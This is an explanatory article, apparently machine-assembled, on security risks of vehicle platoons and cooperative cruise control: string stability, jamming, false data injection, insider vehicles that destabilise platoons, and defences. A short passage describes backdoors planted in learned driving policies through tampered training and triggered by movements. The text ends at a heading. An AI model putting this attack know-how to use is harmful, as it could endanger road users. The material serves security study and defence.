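# Security risks of autonomous vehicle platoons and cooperative driving

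## What is a vehicle platoon, and what information does it act on?

A vehicle platoon is a line of cars or trucks that follow one another closely under automatic control. Typically, a trained driver drives the lead vehicle, and the vehicles behind it set their own speed using sensor readings and radio messages while the people inside them supervise. Vehicles can join or leave the platoon during a trip. Engineers have demonstrated platoons since the 1990s, but their use on public roads remains limited.

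Platooning is attractive because it lets vehicles travel closer together. Taylor, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicular Platoon Communication*, give 15 metres as a working gap inside a platoon, against the 53 metres that British guidance recommends for an ordinary car. For three vehicles, that cuts the empty road between them from 106 metres to 30. Close following also lowers air resistance, so in a platoon of two, the follower can save up to 9.7% of its fuel and the leader up to 5.3%.

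At 90 km/h, a vehicle covers a 15-metre gap in 0.6 seconds. Human drivers usually keep a gap of one to two seconds, so vehicles in a platoon follow each other much more closely than a person would want to. They can do this only while each vehicle receives correct information quickly, so the platoon's security depends heavily on where that information comes from.

### How a vehicle follows the one ahead

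The simplest automatic follower is adaptive cruise control (ACC), which many cars already have. It keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead using only on-board sensors, usually a radar.

Most adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems keep a fixed time gap to the vehicle ahead rather than a fixed distance, so the distance grows with speed. They do this because a line of vehicles holding a fixed distance lacks basic stability, a finding that Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, attribute to studies from the mid-1990s. The international standard for ACC allows time gaps from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

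Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, describe such a system with a short formula. Leaving out sensor delay, the vehicle's acceleration $a$ is

$$a = k_1\,(s - s_0 - T v) + k_2\,(v_{\text{ahead}} - v)$$

where $s$ is the measured gap, $s_0$ is the gap wanted at standstill, $T$ is the time gap, $v$ is the vehicle's own speed and $v_{\text{ahead}}$ is the speed of the vehicle in front. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how hard the car reacts. If the gap is too long, the first bracket is positive and the car speeds up. If the vehicle ahead is slower, the second bracket is negative and the car slows down.

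A car that relies on distance and relative speed reacts late to braking. When the driver ahead brakes, the acceleration changes first, then the speed drops, and then the gap shrinks. Radar measures distance and relative speed, so the car's computer has to compare several readings in a row to work out the acceleration, which takes time. Commercial systems add further delay, which Korbmacher and colleagues attribute to manufacturers' preference for a smooth ride. In one set of track tests they review, ACC cars took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react.

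Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) supplies the missing quantity by radio. Each vehicle broadcasts V2V messages (vehicle-to-vehicle messages), which report its position, speed or acceleration, often along with an identity and its membership of the platoon. One cycle of the control loop then runs like this:

1. The radar measures the gap and the relative speed, and the vehicle's own sensors give its speed.
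2. The radio receives the latest message from the vehicle ahead, including its acceleration.
3. The controller compares the gap and the relative speed with their targets, just as ACC does, and then adds a term proportional to the reported acceleration.
4. The result goes to the engine and brakes as an acceleration command. The vehicle broadcasts its own values to the vehicle behind, and the cycle starts again a fraction of a second later.

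Engineers call the added term feed-forward because it acts before any error in the gap appears. Gong, Zhou and Peeta (2018), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for a Platoon of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, feed in the acceleration of the two vehicles ahead. Korbmacher and colleagues report that, in that work, a link to the nearest vehicle alone already made the platoon much more stable than ACC did.

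Some designs send the acceleration that the vehicle ahead has just commanded as well as its present acceleration, as in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026). Engines and brakes take a moment to respond to a command, so the follower can receive it before the motion of the vehicle ahead changes. Radar cannot detect the command during that time, so the follower briefly acts on a value it cannot check.

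### What the radio link buys

*Platoon Stability and Safety Analysis of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2017) reports that, in its simulated model, the shortest time gap at which disturbances do not grow down the line is 2.101 seconds for ACC and 0.284 seconds for CACC, or roughly 53 and 7 metres at 90 km/h. The threshold depends on the controller and the vehicle. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) describes a simulated controller that meets this condition at 0.5 seconds but not at 0.2. Massow and colleagues cite gaps demonstrated on real cars of 0.7 seconds with a fairly simple controller, 0.3 seconds with mixed vehicles, and about 0.25 seconds with identical ones.

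Radio also has a delay, which matters most when the designer goes back to a fixed distance between cars. Suppose a car pulls away from a traffic light at 2 m/s² and its message takes 0.05 seconds to arrive. If the follower only copies this acceleration, it stays 0.1 m/s slower than the car ahead while both are speeding up, so the gap widens by 10 centimetres every second. To hold the gap, the follower has to accelerate harder than the car ahead for a while, and the third car then has to accelerate even harder.

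Massow and colleagues accept this overshoot and limit the length of the platoon instead. Each message includes a count of the vehicles ahead, and each vehicle adds one. A vehicle that receives a count above the limit drops back to a time gap, which splits the platoon. With this method, they kept production cars less than 3 metres apart as the cars pulled away from standstill, with spacing errors under 20 centimetres. These were short platoons at low speed, and the result does not carry over to a motorway.

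### String stability

The overshoot is one case of a general problem. Any disturbance at the front of a platoon, such as a brief slowdown, passes from vehicle to vehicle, and each vehicle either weakens or amplifies it. A platoon has string stability if a disturbance shrinks, or at least does not grow, as it passes down the line.

The usual test is the ratio of the disturbance's size in one vehicle to its size in the vehicle ahead. *Multi-Objective $H_{\infty}$ Control for String Stability of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2021) lists a drop in speed, a burst of acceleration and an error in the gap as possible measures of the disturbance. If the ratio is $r$ for every vehicle, after $n$ vehicles the disturbance is $r^n$ times its original size.

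Small differences in $r$ have a large effect by the end of a long platoon. If a lead vehicle with ten vehicles behind it slows by 5 km/h, a ratio of 1.1 amplifies the disturbance about 2.6-fold ($1.1^{10} \approx 2.59$), and the last vehicle slows by 13 km/h. A ratio of 0.9 reduces the disturbance to about a third ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$), and the last vehicle slows by less than 2 km/h. A passenger in the second or third vehicle would hardly notice the difference.

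A single ratio is a simplification, because a controller may damp a slow change in speed but amplify a quicker one. *Parasitic actuation delay limits the minimum employable time headway* (2025) therefore uses the strict condition that the ratio stays at or below 1 at every frequency of disturbance. As its title indicates, the delay in engines and brakes also limits how short the time gap can be, and better tuning alone does not remove that limit. In a real line of cars, a disturbance stops growing when a vehicle reaches the limit of its brakes, its automation switches off, or it hits something.

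Gunter and colleagues drove seven commercially available 2018 models from two manufacturers for more than 1,200 miles in total and fitted the formula above to each one. All seven were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap setting. They then lined up seven identical cars behind a computer-controlled lead vehicle, which slowed from 50 to 44 mph. By the last car, the 6 mph disturbance had grown to 25 mph, an average ratio of about 1.23 per car. The last car fell below the minimum speed at which its ACC works, and the system handed control back to the driver. Their simulation of the same test had predicted growth to only 21 mph, so the fitted models, if anything, underestimated how much the cars amplify disturbances.

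Nobody was attacking those cars. One modest slowdown at the front was enough.

Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Milanés and Shladover compared ACC and CACC on four vehicles fitted with both systems. The line was string unstable under ACC but string stable under CACC. This improvement depends on the radio. In the 2017 model above, a vehicle that loses its messages while driving at the shortest CACC gap becomes an ordinary ACC car at about a seventh of the gap that ACC needs.

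### When vehicles learn to cooperate

A vehicle can follow another in one lane using a formula with two or three terms, but such a formula helps much less where a slip road joins a busy highway. There, several vehicles have to agree on which goes first, which makes room and which changes lane, while some of the cars around them have human drivers who are not part of the agreement. Engineers have tried hand-written rules and online optimisation for this, and many now use machine learning to train the behaviour instead.

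Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns observations into driving actions. Hua, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control*, set out the cycle: the agent (here, a vehicle) observes its situation and acts, and it receives a number, the reward, together with a new situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total

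$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and the factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is reinforcement learning with several policies that affect one another.

*Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what a vehicle observes and how it acts during on-ramp merging. Each vehicle's observation is a table of the relative positions and speeds of its five nearest neighbours within 150 metres. The vehicle has five possible actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. A conventional controller turns the chosen action into steering and throttle.

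The reward is a weighted sum in which a collision carries by far the largest penalty. Driving at a good speed adds to the reward, following too closely lowers it, and waiting on the ramp lowers it more as the vehicle nears the end of the ramp. Chen and colleagues give each vehicle the average of its own reward and its neighbours' rewards, so a car on the main road gains when the car beside it merges well. Any yielding to cars on the ramp would come from this averaging, since no rule requires it.

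*Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2025) gives vehicles more information. Each vehicle measures its own state with on-board sensors and receives V2V messages about the cars around it. A roadside unit, a radio station beside the road, sends the average speed and traffic density of each zone near the ramp. In simulation, the share of ramp vehicles that merged without stopping or crashing rose from 16% when 5% of vehicles were automated to 93% when 60% were. Even at 60%, 2.7% of the automated vehicles collided with another vehicle, which is far too high a rate for a motorway.

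However much data the vehicles share, none of them has complete information. Researchers call this partial observation. In *Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving* (2024), each vehicle observes only the vehicles within sensing range and is not told where they are going, much as on a real road, so a policy has to infer their intentions from their movement. Many cooperative policies also store earlier observations to fill the gaps, so what a nearby car did a moment ago can still affect what the vehicle does now.

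Partial observation also makes training difficult. All the vehicles are learning at once, so each one faces constant changes in how the others behave. The common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a central program uses the observations and actions of all the vehicles to estimate how well the group is doing, then uses that estimate to correct each policy. On the road, each vehicle acts only on its own observation, without the central program.

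Chen et al. and Ibork et al. both train a single policy that every automated vehicle runs. This makes learning faster, because each vehicle's experience improves the policy for all of them. It should also mean that all the vehicles share any weakness in the policy.

### Four kinds of observation

Whether a formula or a neural network does the driving, the security question is who can change its inputs. Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *BLAST*, a work on attacks against cooperating learned agents, sort what such an agent observes into four kinds. Applied to a merging vehicle, they look like this:

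| What the vehicle observes | Example during a merge | How it arrives | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own state | Speed, lane, distance to the merge point | On-board sensors | The vehicle itself |
| Its teammates' state | Speed and acceleration of the other cooperating vehicles | V2V messages, radar | The teammates |
| The surroundings | Lane layout, length of the ramp | Maps, cameras | Mostly the road authority |
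| External inputs | Position and speed of a human-driven car | Radar, cameras | Any road user nearby |

External inputs are the part of the observation set by road users outside the cooperating group. Unlike the rest of the observation, they are outside the control of both the system's designers and the vehicles in the group. Fang and colleagues identify them as an opening for attackers for this reason.

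These kinds do not map onto separate channels, because an external input can arrive through either the radio or the sensors. Neither channel is therefore safe from outside influence. *Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Feedback Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Miao, 2020) separates the two channels in its driving policy, which takes the vehicle's own observations and the information shared by others as distinct inputs. But shared information can also carry external input. In *Z-Merge*, vehicles report the cars around them to the roadside unit, which turns the reports into zone averages. A human driver who moves slowly on the ramp lowers the average speed that every automated vehicle receives, including those too far away to detect that driver. An outsider can therefore change the data even when they are accurate and come from a trusted source.

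### Why authentication does not settle the matter

Authentication is the standard protection for radio messages. A digital signature lets the receiver check that a message came from the holder of a valid credential and that nobody altered it on the way. The receiver can then reject made-up messages sent by a stranger at the roadside. But a signature does not show that the contents are true, so an attacker with a valid credential can still send false information (false data injection). A follower can catch some false reports by comparing the reported speed with its own radar reading. This is one reason Massow and colleagues prefer messages from the vehicle directly ahead, the only one the follower can see clearly.

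Suppose a stranger in an ordinary car pulls in front of the platoon and brakes for no reason. The leader's radar measures this correctly, so the leader brakes, as it should, and broadcasts a true, correctly signed message. The first follower verifies the signature, confirms the message with its own radar, and brakes too, as does the next one. Every check passes because every message is true, but the platoon still slows down. If the platoon is string unstable, the vehicles at the back slow down most.

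The designer cannot tell the vehicles to ignore such inputs either. When the car ahead brakes, the vehicle behind should brake too, whatever the reason, and a platoon that ignored suspicious braking would eventually hit a car that had braked for a child. The designer can still choose how strongly the vehicles react and how far the reaction spreads.

### Who the attacker might be

An outsider has no credentials and no access to the vehicles' software. Outsiders can jam the radio, and Taylor and colleagues note that a platoon cannot continue to operate under jamming. They can also interfere with the platoon by how they drive, which requires only a car, a driving licence and a place in nearby traffic. To a witness, this may look like nothing worse than bad driving. However, the attacker has to be present, where cameras can record them and they are exposed to the consequences.

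An insider controls an accepted member of the cooperating group, with valid credentials. The insider could be the vehicle's owner or someone who has broken into its computer. Insiders can do everything outsiders can, and they can also sign false messages that pass authentication. They have a further advantage because the vehicles behind theirs are built to copy what it does. The operator can revoke the credential, but someone must first identify which vehicle is sending false messages.

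An attacker can also tamper with a learned policy during training, before the vehicle reaches the road. The usual aim is to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the policy observes a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Fang and colleagues consider two ways this could happen. A company that lacks the computers or skills to train a policy may outsource the work to a contractor, who plants the backdoor. Alternatively, one participant in a shared system may retrain a clean policy and return it to the team as a hidden "traitor". In both cases, they assume that the attacker can change some of the training data, including the rewards, but not the structure of the network.

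These roles can combine. In Fang and colleagues' attack, someone tampers with training to plant a backdoor in an agent, and a short sequence of movements near that agent triggers it. Whoever makes the movements needs no credentials and sends no messages, so they can appear to be a stranger. Fang and colleagues tested the attack in simulated games and mention connected vehicles only as a possible application.

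## How much harm can one vehicle do to a platoon by the way it moves?

Any car that brakes as hard as it can may cause a crash, with or without automation. In a platoon, even modest changes of speed might do more harm than they would among human drivers, because the vehicles around an attacker respond automatically and predictably. Most of the research on this concerns platoons run by fixed formulas. Much of it comes from one group of engineers around Ryan Gerdes, originally at Utah State University, so many of the studies share a model of the platoon and that model's weaknesses.

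### Rocking the platoon

In a doctoral thesis, Dadras (2019), in *Security of Vehicular Platooning*, analysed platoons in which each follower reacts to the vehicle behind as well as the one ahead. This two-way control can hold a fixed distance between vehicles with on-board sensors alone, as long as someone tunes it to the number of vehicles. A follower's acceleration is

$$a = k_p\,(e_{\text{ahead}} - e_{\text{behind}}) + k_d\,(w_{\text{ahead}} - w_{\text{behind}})$$

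where $e$ is the amount by which a gap exceeds its target and $w$ is the rate at which that gap is growing. If the gap ahead is too long, the vehicle speeds up. If the gap behind is too long, it slows down so that the vehicle behind can catch up.

The platoon obeys the same equations as a row of weights joined by springs and shock absorbers. The $k_p$ term acts as the spring, pulling the vehicles back to their proper spacing, and the $k_d$ term acts as the shock absorber, damping any oscillation. Like the row of weights, the platoon oscillates most easily at certain frequencies.

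The attacker first changes how its own vehicle responds to differences in speed, so that the vehicle amplifies oscillations in the platoon's speed instead of damping them. The attacker then speeds up and slows down repeatedly. Neighbouring vehicles respond as their controllers require, the next vehicles respond to them, and the platoon brakes and accelerates harder with each cycle. The attacker sends no false messages and does not alter the other vehicles' software.

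Dadras describes an attacker at the back of a platoon who wants the vehicles ahead to run into the leader. Simply accelerating would work, because each vehicle in turn would speed up to protect the gap behind it. But if the attacker first makes the platoon oscillate, the vehicles can collide at relative speeds 60% higher on average, with 160% more kinetic energy.

This attacker is an insider, though its place in the line matters more here than a valid credential. Under two-way control with sensors only, a vehicle reacts to whatever it treats as its neighbour. The last vehicle reacts only to the one ahead of it, so it does not respond to a stranger tailgating the platoon. A stranger in front of the leader is a different case, which Dadras's model leaves out. The track test described earlier, in which a slowdown grew along a line of ACC cars, comes close to it.

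### What the proof covers

Dadras models the whole platoon as one linear system, $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, where $x$ lists the positions and speeds of all the vehicles, $u$ contains the accelerations that the leader and the attacker add, and the matrix $A$ contains every vehicle's control rule. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $A$ contributes a part to a disturbance that changes over time as $e^{\lambda t}$. The disturbance dies away if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, and grows if even one has a positive real part. The attacker can change only the entries of $A$ that describe its own vehicle, but Dadras proves that this is enough to make disturbances grow from any position behind the leader.

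The theorem assumes that all the vehicles are identical, have the same settings, and travel at a constant speed in a straight, dedicated lane. It also assumes that the controller is linear and acts without delay, and that the attacker is already in the platoon, does not lead it, and drives a car no more powerful than the others.

The written proof has a gap. It relies on the claim that if $x^{\top}Ax > 0$ for some vector $x$, then $A$ has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. This is true for symmetric matrices, but $A$ is not symmetric. For example, the matrix with rows $(-1, 10)$ and $(0, -1)$ meets the condition at $x = (1, 1)$, but both of its eigenvalues are $-1$. The conclusion still looks sound for platoons of three to ten vehicles, because Dadras also calculated the onset of instability numerically for every attacker position. It is plausible for longer platoons, but this argument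 does not prove it.

A platoon can pass the usual design test, string stability, and still be vulnerable to the attack. String stability means that disturbances do not grow from one vehicle to the next, but in an unstable platoon the swaying grows over time. Dadras describes an attacked platoon of three vehicles that is string stable but unstable over time, and one of twenty vehicles that is stable over time but not string stable. A designer therefore has to check both. Dadras also obtained similar behaviour from a nonlinear controller that reacts only to the vehicle ahead, so the weakness is not limited to two-way control.

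In a platoon of five whose leader ignores its followers, an attacker in third or last place could in principle bring the other vehicles to positions and speeds of its choice. An attacker in fourth place controls only six independent combinations of the eight gaps and relative speeds. But this test ignores how hard the attacker would have to accelerate. In a master's thesis, *Autonomous Highway Systems Safety and Security*, Sajjad (2017) calculated the effort for a five-second attack. Some of the arrangements needed accelerations above 10,000 m/s², which is roughly a thousand times what a car can manage and much more than it takes to make the platoon sway. Complete control of a platoon is therefore more a mathematical result than a practical threat.

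### Wasting fuel without a crash

An attacker may prefer to go unnoticed. In 2013, Gerdes, Winstead and Heaslip showed that a hostile vehicle in a typical platoon could subtly influence the motion of the vehicles around it and raise their energy use by 20% to 300%.

In *An Efficiency-Motivated Attack Against Vehicles in a Platoon*, Cornelio Sosa (2014) found in simulation that the amount of fuel an attacking vehicle can waste by accelerating and braking depends heavily on the platoon. In the thesis's scenario, a haulage company slips a vehicle into a rival's platoons to raise the rival's costs. A genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions over many rounds, searched for the pattern of accelerating and braking that burned the most fuel. It rejected any pattern that caused a collision, required more than the cars could do, or left the platoon out of formation at the end.

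Cornelio Sosa compared two-way control with a leader-follower design, in which each vehicle watches the one ahead and also receives the leader's intended speed by radio. With the attacker in its best position, the whole platoon used this much extra fuel:

| Vehicles in the platoon | Two-way control | Leader-follower control |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 140% | below 94% |
| 8 | 80% | 94% |
| 20 | 35% | 65% |

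Under two-way control, the attacker does the most damage from the last position, and the percentage falls steadily as the platoon gets longer. In the leader-follower design, the attacker can affect only the vehicles behind it, so it does the most damage from directly behind the leader.

The attacker's position matters even more when it targets a single vehicle. In a two-way platoon of ten, an attacker directly behind its victim near the back could raise the victim's fuel use by 122%, while an attacker in second position could raise the last vehicle's by only 8%. In the leader-follower design, an attacker raised the fuel use of a victim anywhere behind it by 80% to 110%, but did not raise the fuel use of vehicles ahead.

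These percentages probably overstate what would happen on a motorway. The simulated cars travelled at about 40 km/h with one-metre gaps, and the fuel model was based on a 1995 Honda Accord. A car holding a steady 40 km/h burns little fuel, so repeated acceleration raises its fuel use by a large percentage. Modern cars would also waste less energy. Cornelio Sosa assumed regenerative braking that recovers half of the braking energy, and found that it saved 35% to 50% of the energy that ordinary brakes would have wasted. The thesis includes no test of the attack on physical vehicles and lists one as future work.

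Cornelio Sosa recommends long platoons, fast controllers and regenerative braking, and suggests moving a suspect vehicle to the back. Moving it there makes sense only in the leader-follower design, where the last vehicle affects no other vehicle. Under two-way control, it would put the attacker where it does the most harm.

### From a platoon to a stream of traffic

String stability partly protects a line of cars from a single attacker. Dunn (2015), in *Attacker-Induced Traffic Flow Instability in a Stream of Automated Vehicles*, simulated a line of twenty cars in which the disturbance from one attacker faded with distance behind it. Destabilising a long stream takes several attacking cars spread along it. Some of their drivers may not know that someone has altered their car's controller.

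In a simulated stream of 100 vehicles, eight attackers were enough to destabilize traffic, but six were not. String stability explains this sharp threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that each normal car passes on 97% of a disturbance and each attacker multiplies it by 1.45. With six attackers, the disturbance shrinks to about half its size over the whole stream ($1.45^6 \times 0.97^{94} \approx 0.53$). With eight, it grows by about 19% ($1.45^8 \times 0.97^{92} \approx 1.19$). Dunn also tested an attack on a line of six small experimental vehicles, with the attacker directly behind the leader.

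Dunn's attackers need to know how the other cars' controllers work, and the cars must already be string stable, which commercial ACC cars were not in the tests described earlier. Gunter, Li and colleagues (2021) dropped both conditions in *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance while remaining stealthy*. They assumed someone had tampered with the ACC software in the supply chain so that affected cars occasionally brake at random for a few seconds. The cars do not coordinate, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the surrounding traffic.

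Gunter and colleagues simulated three kilometres of a busy American motorway where one vehicle in five used ACC and the rest had human drivers. Between 1% and 4% of all vehicles were compromised. In moderate congestion, the strongest attack lowered the average speed by more than 7%. In dense traffic, the number of vehicles getting through fell by up to 3%, or almost 300 an hour, but the effect on speed was unclear. The researchers suggest that chance variation between runs may partly explain this, or that dense traffic already has so many stop-and-go waves that a few more make little difference.

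These losses are modest, involve no crashes, and are hard to trace. The researchers trained a neural network on speed records from normal cars, of the kind a traffic authority might collect from phones, and used it to flag unusual cars. For the strongest attack in moderate congestion, it flagged 2.4% of the compromised cars and 2% of the innocent ones, barely better than picking cars at random. It did best in light traffic, where it caught 11% of the compromised cars. Attacks much stronger than these do stand out, but then the cars stuck behind the attacker look just as abnormal. An observer has to see every vehicle and find the one at the front of the jam to tell them apart.

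Gunter and colleagues also tried the attack on a commercially available Toyota RAV4 on an isolated road. They connected a device to the car's internal network and overwrote the acceleration commands from its ACC. The car slowed from 40 mph to a stop with nothing in front of it. Two published methods for detecting intrusions on such networks caught almost none of the false commands, because they check the timing and order of messages but not their content.

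The road test shows that the car obeys such commands, but the researchers had physical access to it, so the test does not show that an attacker could get them into thousands of cars. The effect on traffic has only been simulated. The study also does not account for the driver, who might well switch off an ACC system that keeps braking for no reason. An ordinary driver could produce the same braking by foot, so the advantage of compromising the software is that an attacker could do it in many cars at once.

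### Handing the cars back to their drivers

The attacks described so far come from a vehicle, or software in a vehicle, that is part of the traffic it disrupts. *The Disbanding Attack*, by Al-Hashimi, Oza and colleagues, describes an attack from outside the traffic that exploits a safety measure. When automation fails in a platoon, the human drivers take over, and the European SARTRE platooning project recommended dissolving the whole platoon if even one vehicle returns to manual control. An attacker at the roadside who jams or deceives one vehicle's sensors can therefore make every driver in the platoon take over, and drivers who suddenly have to take over tend to brake.

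An attack may leave the targeted platoon unharmed but endanger the platoons behind it. In a simulation of twenty platoons of ten vehicles each, an attacker disbanded only the first. Its vehicles slowed down and avoided a crash, but the slowdown grew as it spread back, and the fifth platoon behind came to a complete stop for almost 30 seconds. The whole line took 10 minutes to recover, and a line of 80 platoons took 43 minutes. When the attacker attacked every other platoon in turn, 55% of the vehicles in the platoons it had left alone collided.

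Whether vehicles collide depends largely on how quickly their engines and brakes respond. In simulations with five-metre gaps and one platoon disbanded, vehicles avoided crashes when the response delay was 0.1 seconds, the shortest simulated, but crashed when it was 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The simulations used a standard car-following formula to represent human drivers, so the results depend on how well that formula describes the way a startled person drives.

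Al-Hashimi and colleagues propose a simple remedy in which each vehicle in an intact platoon compares the distance it is about to cover with the distance the vehicle ahead is about to cover. If its own distance is longer, it slows early instead of braking hard later. At a delay of 0.3 seconds, this rule prevented the crashes and cut the average deviation from the intended speed from 41% to 26%. A central computer with full data on every vehicle cut it only slightly further, to 25%. At 0.5 seconds, some vehicles still crashed under either method, but in one case with four-metre gaps, the rule halved the share of vehicles involved from 58% to 29%.

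The rule needs a radio message containing the commanded acceleration of the vehicle ahead, so an attacker who jams both the radio and the sensors would presumably disable the rule.

In the hardware test, the researchers used nine small robots in three platoons and ordered the first platoon to disband. Without the remedy, the robots behind slowed abruptly and at least one stopped, but none collided. With the remedy, they slowed gradually and kept moving, and the average speed deviation fell from 30% to about 20%. This is small-scale evidence that the slowdown occurs and that the remedy reduces it. The test did not reproduce the collisions, and it did not include a real attack on sensors or a human driver.

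### Finding the attacker and working around it

Platoons have one advantage over ordinary traffic for detecting an attacker, because every vehicle should be following a known control rule. Dadras estimates each vehicle's rule from its recorded motion and looks for the one that differs. Gunter and colleagues say this kind of method is quick to compute and can identify the individual attacker. However, it needs detailed data on the platoon's motion, and a vehicle with a fault or an unusual load might also look different.

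Sajjad's thesis describes how the other vehicles can respond. Under two-way control, a vehicle next to an attacker tries to balance the gaps in front and behind, so it passes the attacker's movements on to its other neighbour. Sajjad has each vehicle watch both neighbours with its own sensors. If one appears hostile, the vehicle stops balancing the gaps and controls only its gap to the other neighbour. It does this with a sliding mode controller, which corrects errors forcefully enough to keep them within a fixed bound.

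In simulation, this almost eliminated collisions when the attacker's car was no more powerful than the others, and it greatly reduced the damage when the attacker's car was more powerful. A few collisions remained because the detector wrongly cleared the attacker and was slow to raise the alarm again. Sajjad also tried the controller on small robots, but the run with detection assumed that detection was perfect, so it tested only the response to an attacker. No controller can prevent a collision when a vehicle is caught between a stopped car and one that accelerates into it from behind.

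Another approach, described in *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024), is to isolate a compromised vehicle by changing which vehicles take information from which. A coordinator running on every vehicle makes these changes, altering the existing arrangement as little as possible. It responds to false acceleration data, so an attacker who reports its hostile movements truthfully might not trigger it. The paper also acknowledges that when the compromised vehicle is last in the platoon, the others cannot tell whether the attack on it is over, which makes it difficult to decide when to end the isolation.

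### Planning for the worst attacker

Dadras's result concerns a platoon that keeps to its usual control rule throughout the attack. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach and Evaluation of Adversarial Vehicular Platooning*, Sajjad, Sharma and Gerdes (2017) let the defenders adapt. They treat the attack as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and calculate the best strategy for each. In their simulations, the attacker could not significantly reduce the platoon's stability under normal conditions. The platoon came close to instability only when the researchers set up the game almost unfairly in the attacker's favour.

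This is consistent with the earlier result because the defenders now choose their controller with the attacker in mind. But it depends on the score that both sides play for. A real attacker may want something else, such as a single crash regardless of the harm to itself, and the best defence for one score may not be the best for another.

In *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, Hadizadeh Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017) study attacks without assuming what the attacker wants. They calculate a region that contains every combination of gaps and speeds an attacker could cause if the commands it can influence stay below a given limit. They then tighten the limit until the region contains no combination in which a gap is zero. Within the model, this proves that no sequence of commands below that limit can cause a crash.

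A simulation of three vehicles, one metre apart at 60 km/h, illustrates the method. Each vehicle has a basic controller that uses its sensors and a second one that adds commands based on radio data, and the limit applies to the second. With the original limits of about 1 m/s², an attacker who took over the radio-based commands made two vehicles collide. The method produced safe limits of roughly 0.2 m/s², and with them the same attack caused no crash. However, the platoon then takes longer to settle at its intended speed, so it loses part of the quick response that engineers added the radio link to achieve.

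The guarantee covers a platoon that starts in its proper formation and an attacker who can act only through the limited commands. It would hold against someone who feeds false data to an otherwise intact vehicle, but not against Dadras's attacker, who has rewritten the controller of their own car and can remove the limit.

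## What happens when vehicles share false information?

An attacker can also disrupt a platoon without driving badly, by interfering with the radio messages that let the other CACC vehicles follow so closely. The attacker can make these messages go missing, arrive late or contain wrong values.

Jamming stops messages from arriving. The attacker may drown them out with noise, transmit out of turn so that other vehicles keep waiting for the channel, or send so many signed messages that receivers cannot verify them all in time. In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine message, such as an emergency-braking warning, and retransmits it later or elsewhere. In false data injection, the attacker sends a false position, speed or acceleration.

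The V2V security standards prevent most replay attacks by requiring a time and a signature on every message. A receiver with an accurate clock can discard old messages, and changing the time invalidates the signature. *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2017) therefore treats replay and forged identities as largely solved. It concentrates on jamming, which signatures can't prevent, and on insiders, who have valid signatures of their own.

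An insider can send false information without breaking any cryptography. A vehicle keeps its signing keys in a tamper-resistant chip, but malware that arrives through the entertainment system could make the chip sign false values. Someone could also extract the keys from an older chip.

Vehicles receive several certificates and switch between them so that nobody can track their journeys. But an attacker who manages to use several certificates at once can make one car look like many, which researchers call a Sybil attack.

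### Three controllers under the same attacks

Van der Heijden and colleagues simulated a platoon of eight vehicles whose leader repeatedly sped up and slowed down. One follower was an insider. They compared three controllers:

- A fixed-distance controller uses the speed and acceleration of the leader and of the vehicle ahead.
- A loss-tolerant controller uses the acceleration of the vehicle ahead, and estimates it when messages stop arriving.
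- A consensus controller uses the position, speed and acceleration of every vehicle in the platoon, and keeps longer gaps.

| Controller | Jamming | False position | False speed | False acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-distance | Crashes at every gap from 5 to 20 metres | No crashes | Crashes | Crashes |
| Loss-tolerant | A few crashes at low speed | No crashes | No crashes | Crashes |
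| Consensus | A few crashes | Crashes | No crashes | No crashes |

A false value does harm only if the controller uses it. Only the consensus controller used reported positions directly. It was also the only one to crash when they were false. False acceleration values are dangerous to the other two controllers because of the feed-forward term that lets CACC react quickly. If a message falsely reports that the vehicle ahead is speeding up, the follower accelerates before its radar can show that the gap is shrinking.

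Under jamming, most crashes with the fixed-distance controller happened at speed differences of roughly 1 to 4 m/s (4 to 15 km/h). The attacker did not need precise timing, since the window for causing a crash lasted at least two seconds. A longer gap usually softened the impact but did not always prevent it. With 20-metre gaps, the vehicle behind the insider avoided hitting the insider but was hit by the next vehicle.

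These figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast, because the jamming was total and some of the false values were far outside what a car can do. Van der Heijden and colleagues say that simple plausibility checks could catch most of the false data they sent. Partial jamming does less damage. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe an earlier study by Alipour-Fanid and colleagues in which a drone above the platoon blocked only some of the messages. CACC then needed a time gap of 1.7 seconds for string stability, compared with 2.2 seconds for ACC, so the platoon lost most, but not all, of the benefit of its radio.

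### False reports that agree with one another

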